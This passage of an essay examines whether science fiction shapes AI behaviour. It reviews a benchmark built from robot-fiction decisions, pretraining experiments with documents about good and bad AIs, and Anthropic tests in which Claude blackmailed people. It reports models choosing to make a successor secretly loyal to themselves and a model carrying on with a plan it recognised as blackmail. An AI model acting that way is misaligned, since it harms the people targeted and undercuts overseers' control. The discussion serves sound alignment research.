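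1. A language model listed 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. Most were films, series and novels, but 95 were scientific books.
2. The model recalled the important decisions in each work without consulting the text, and described each situation in general terms.
3. It wrote down what the character had done and invented better and worse alternatives, which gave 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.
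4. It wrote thousands of rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. The researchers combined some of these into lists called constitutions.
5. Three people judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions. These questions came from six works, including "Runaround", *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*.

The main results use the 189 answers on which all three people agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time when it judged which answers were desirable, and up to 95.8% when it had a constitution to consult. The comparison with fiction is weak evidence about fiction in general, since it rests on at most a few dozen decisions, some from stories about the end of mankind. Part of the improvement with a constitution may come from an easier question, since the model then only had to decide whether an answer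 broke the rules, not whether it was desirable.

Asimov's Three Laws were among the rule sets that scored 95.8%, after a model had revised them once to remove ethical problems. The original Laws scored 91.0%, as did the single instruction to do what is best for humanity, so the model must have supplied most of the judgement itself. The test therefore shows little about the quality of the Laws and doesn't prove Clarke wrong.

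The researchers then told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. The original Laws now scored 70.9% and the revised ones 45.0%, although the revision had helped in the ordinary test. A constitution of 128 rules drawn from science fiction scored 92.3%. After ten rounds of revision it was about 309,000 characters long, and few people would want to check it by hand.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. It attributed 14.8% of them to misread orders, 11.9% to conflicting goals and only 5.1% to self-preservation. If these labels are right, fiction is less often about the machine's will than Hermann suggests, and literal-wish stories are very common. But the model was working from memory. In one question, it described Skynet as launching its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself. If the model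 often made that mistake, it would have undercounted self-preservation.

One of the 51 questions was about Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Gemini rejected that course, and Sermanet and colleagues concluded that an AI with broad abilities would be unlikely to misunderstand an order so badly. A quiz answer about a story already in the model's training data is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and they acknowledge this limitation for the whole test. A model that can identify what people would object to may also still do it. In one of the blackmail tests that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and carries on.

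### Stories in training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained four fairly small language models on different amounts and kinds of such text. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, including passages about evil machines such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behave badly for one model and well for the other.

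The team then gave each model thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
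|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Something in ordinary writing about AI therefore made the models make worse choices. The experiment can't show that fiction was responsible, because the team removed news and research about AI along with the stories. It also removed warnings about dangerous AI, so the harm could have come from AI risk writing as easily as from fiction like *The Terminator*.

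The harm from training on documents about bad AIs did not always last. All four models later had the same training to follow instructions and behave safely. When then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 21% for the model given extra documents about bad AIs. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the same documents only near the end of the first stage of training, the model chose badly about 42% of the time.

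Tice and colleagues also tried using stories as a remedy. One set consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents about specific dangers, which included news articles, textbook chapters, science-fiction passages and film plots. They point out that most of a novel is plot, scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from Huck's story to the design of its successor.

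Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude did behave worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They consider science fiction the most likely source of these expectations.

Researchers trained models on new stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The models misbehaved less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A larger set of stories, combined with documents about the constitution, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories to the documents they were already using. Many of these stories showed an AI calmly handling difficult everyday conversations and narrated its reasons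 and feelings. Bad behaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

These results show that stories can help, but not that stories caused the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A remedy other than fiction also worked. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, brought the average rate on three such tests down from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues are also unsure which features of the stories mattered, and think that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked.

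Testing the suspicion about science fiction directly would require training one model without fiction about AI and another without non-fiction about AI, then comparing both with a model trained on both kinds of writing. If removing the fiction alone produced most of the improvement that Tice and colleagues saw, the stories would be mainly responsible for the problem. If removing the non-fiction did, writing about AI risk would be more responsible than science fiction.

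### Models and researchers

People and models learn from stories in different ways, so these experiments don't prove that robot fiction misled researchers. Gips read the Three Laws, called them laws for slaves and based his paper on other ideas. Yudkowsky could notice that he was treating a character in a novel as evidence and write an essay against the habit. Training adjusts a model to predict whatever text it receives, so even an essay that condemns killer robots gives it more text about killer robots to learn from.

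The experiments do make one of the critics' general claims more believable, that descriptions of AI can affect real systems even if nobody mistakes them for fact. They also give some support to the advice of the Royal Society, which recommended a wider range of stories and thought that controlling them was neither possible nor desirable. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, although the examples that worked best were only partly fiction.

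Tice and colleagues could train the same model with and without text about HAL, but nobody can run that experiment on earlier researchers. Engelberger, for example, had read Asimov, and nobody can compare him with a version of himself who hadn't.
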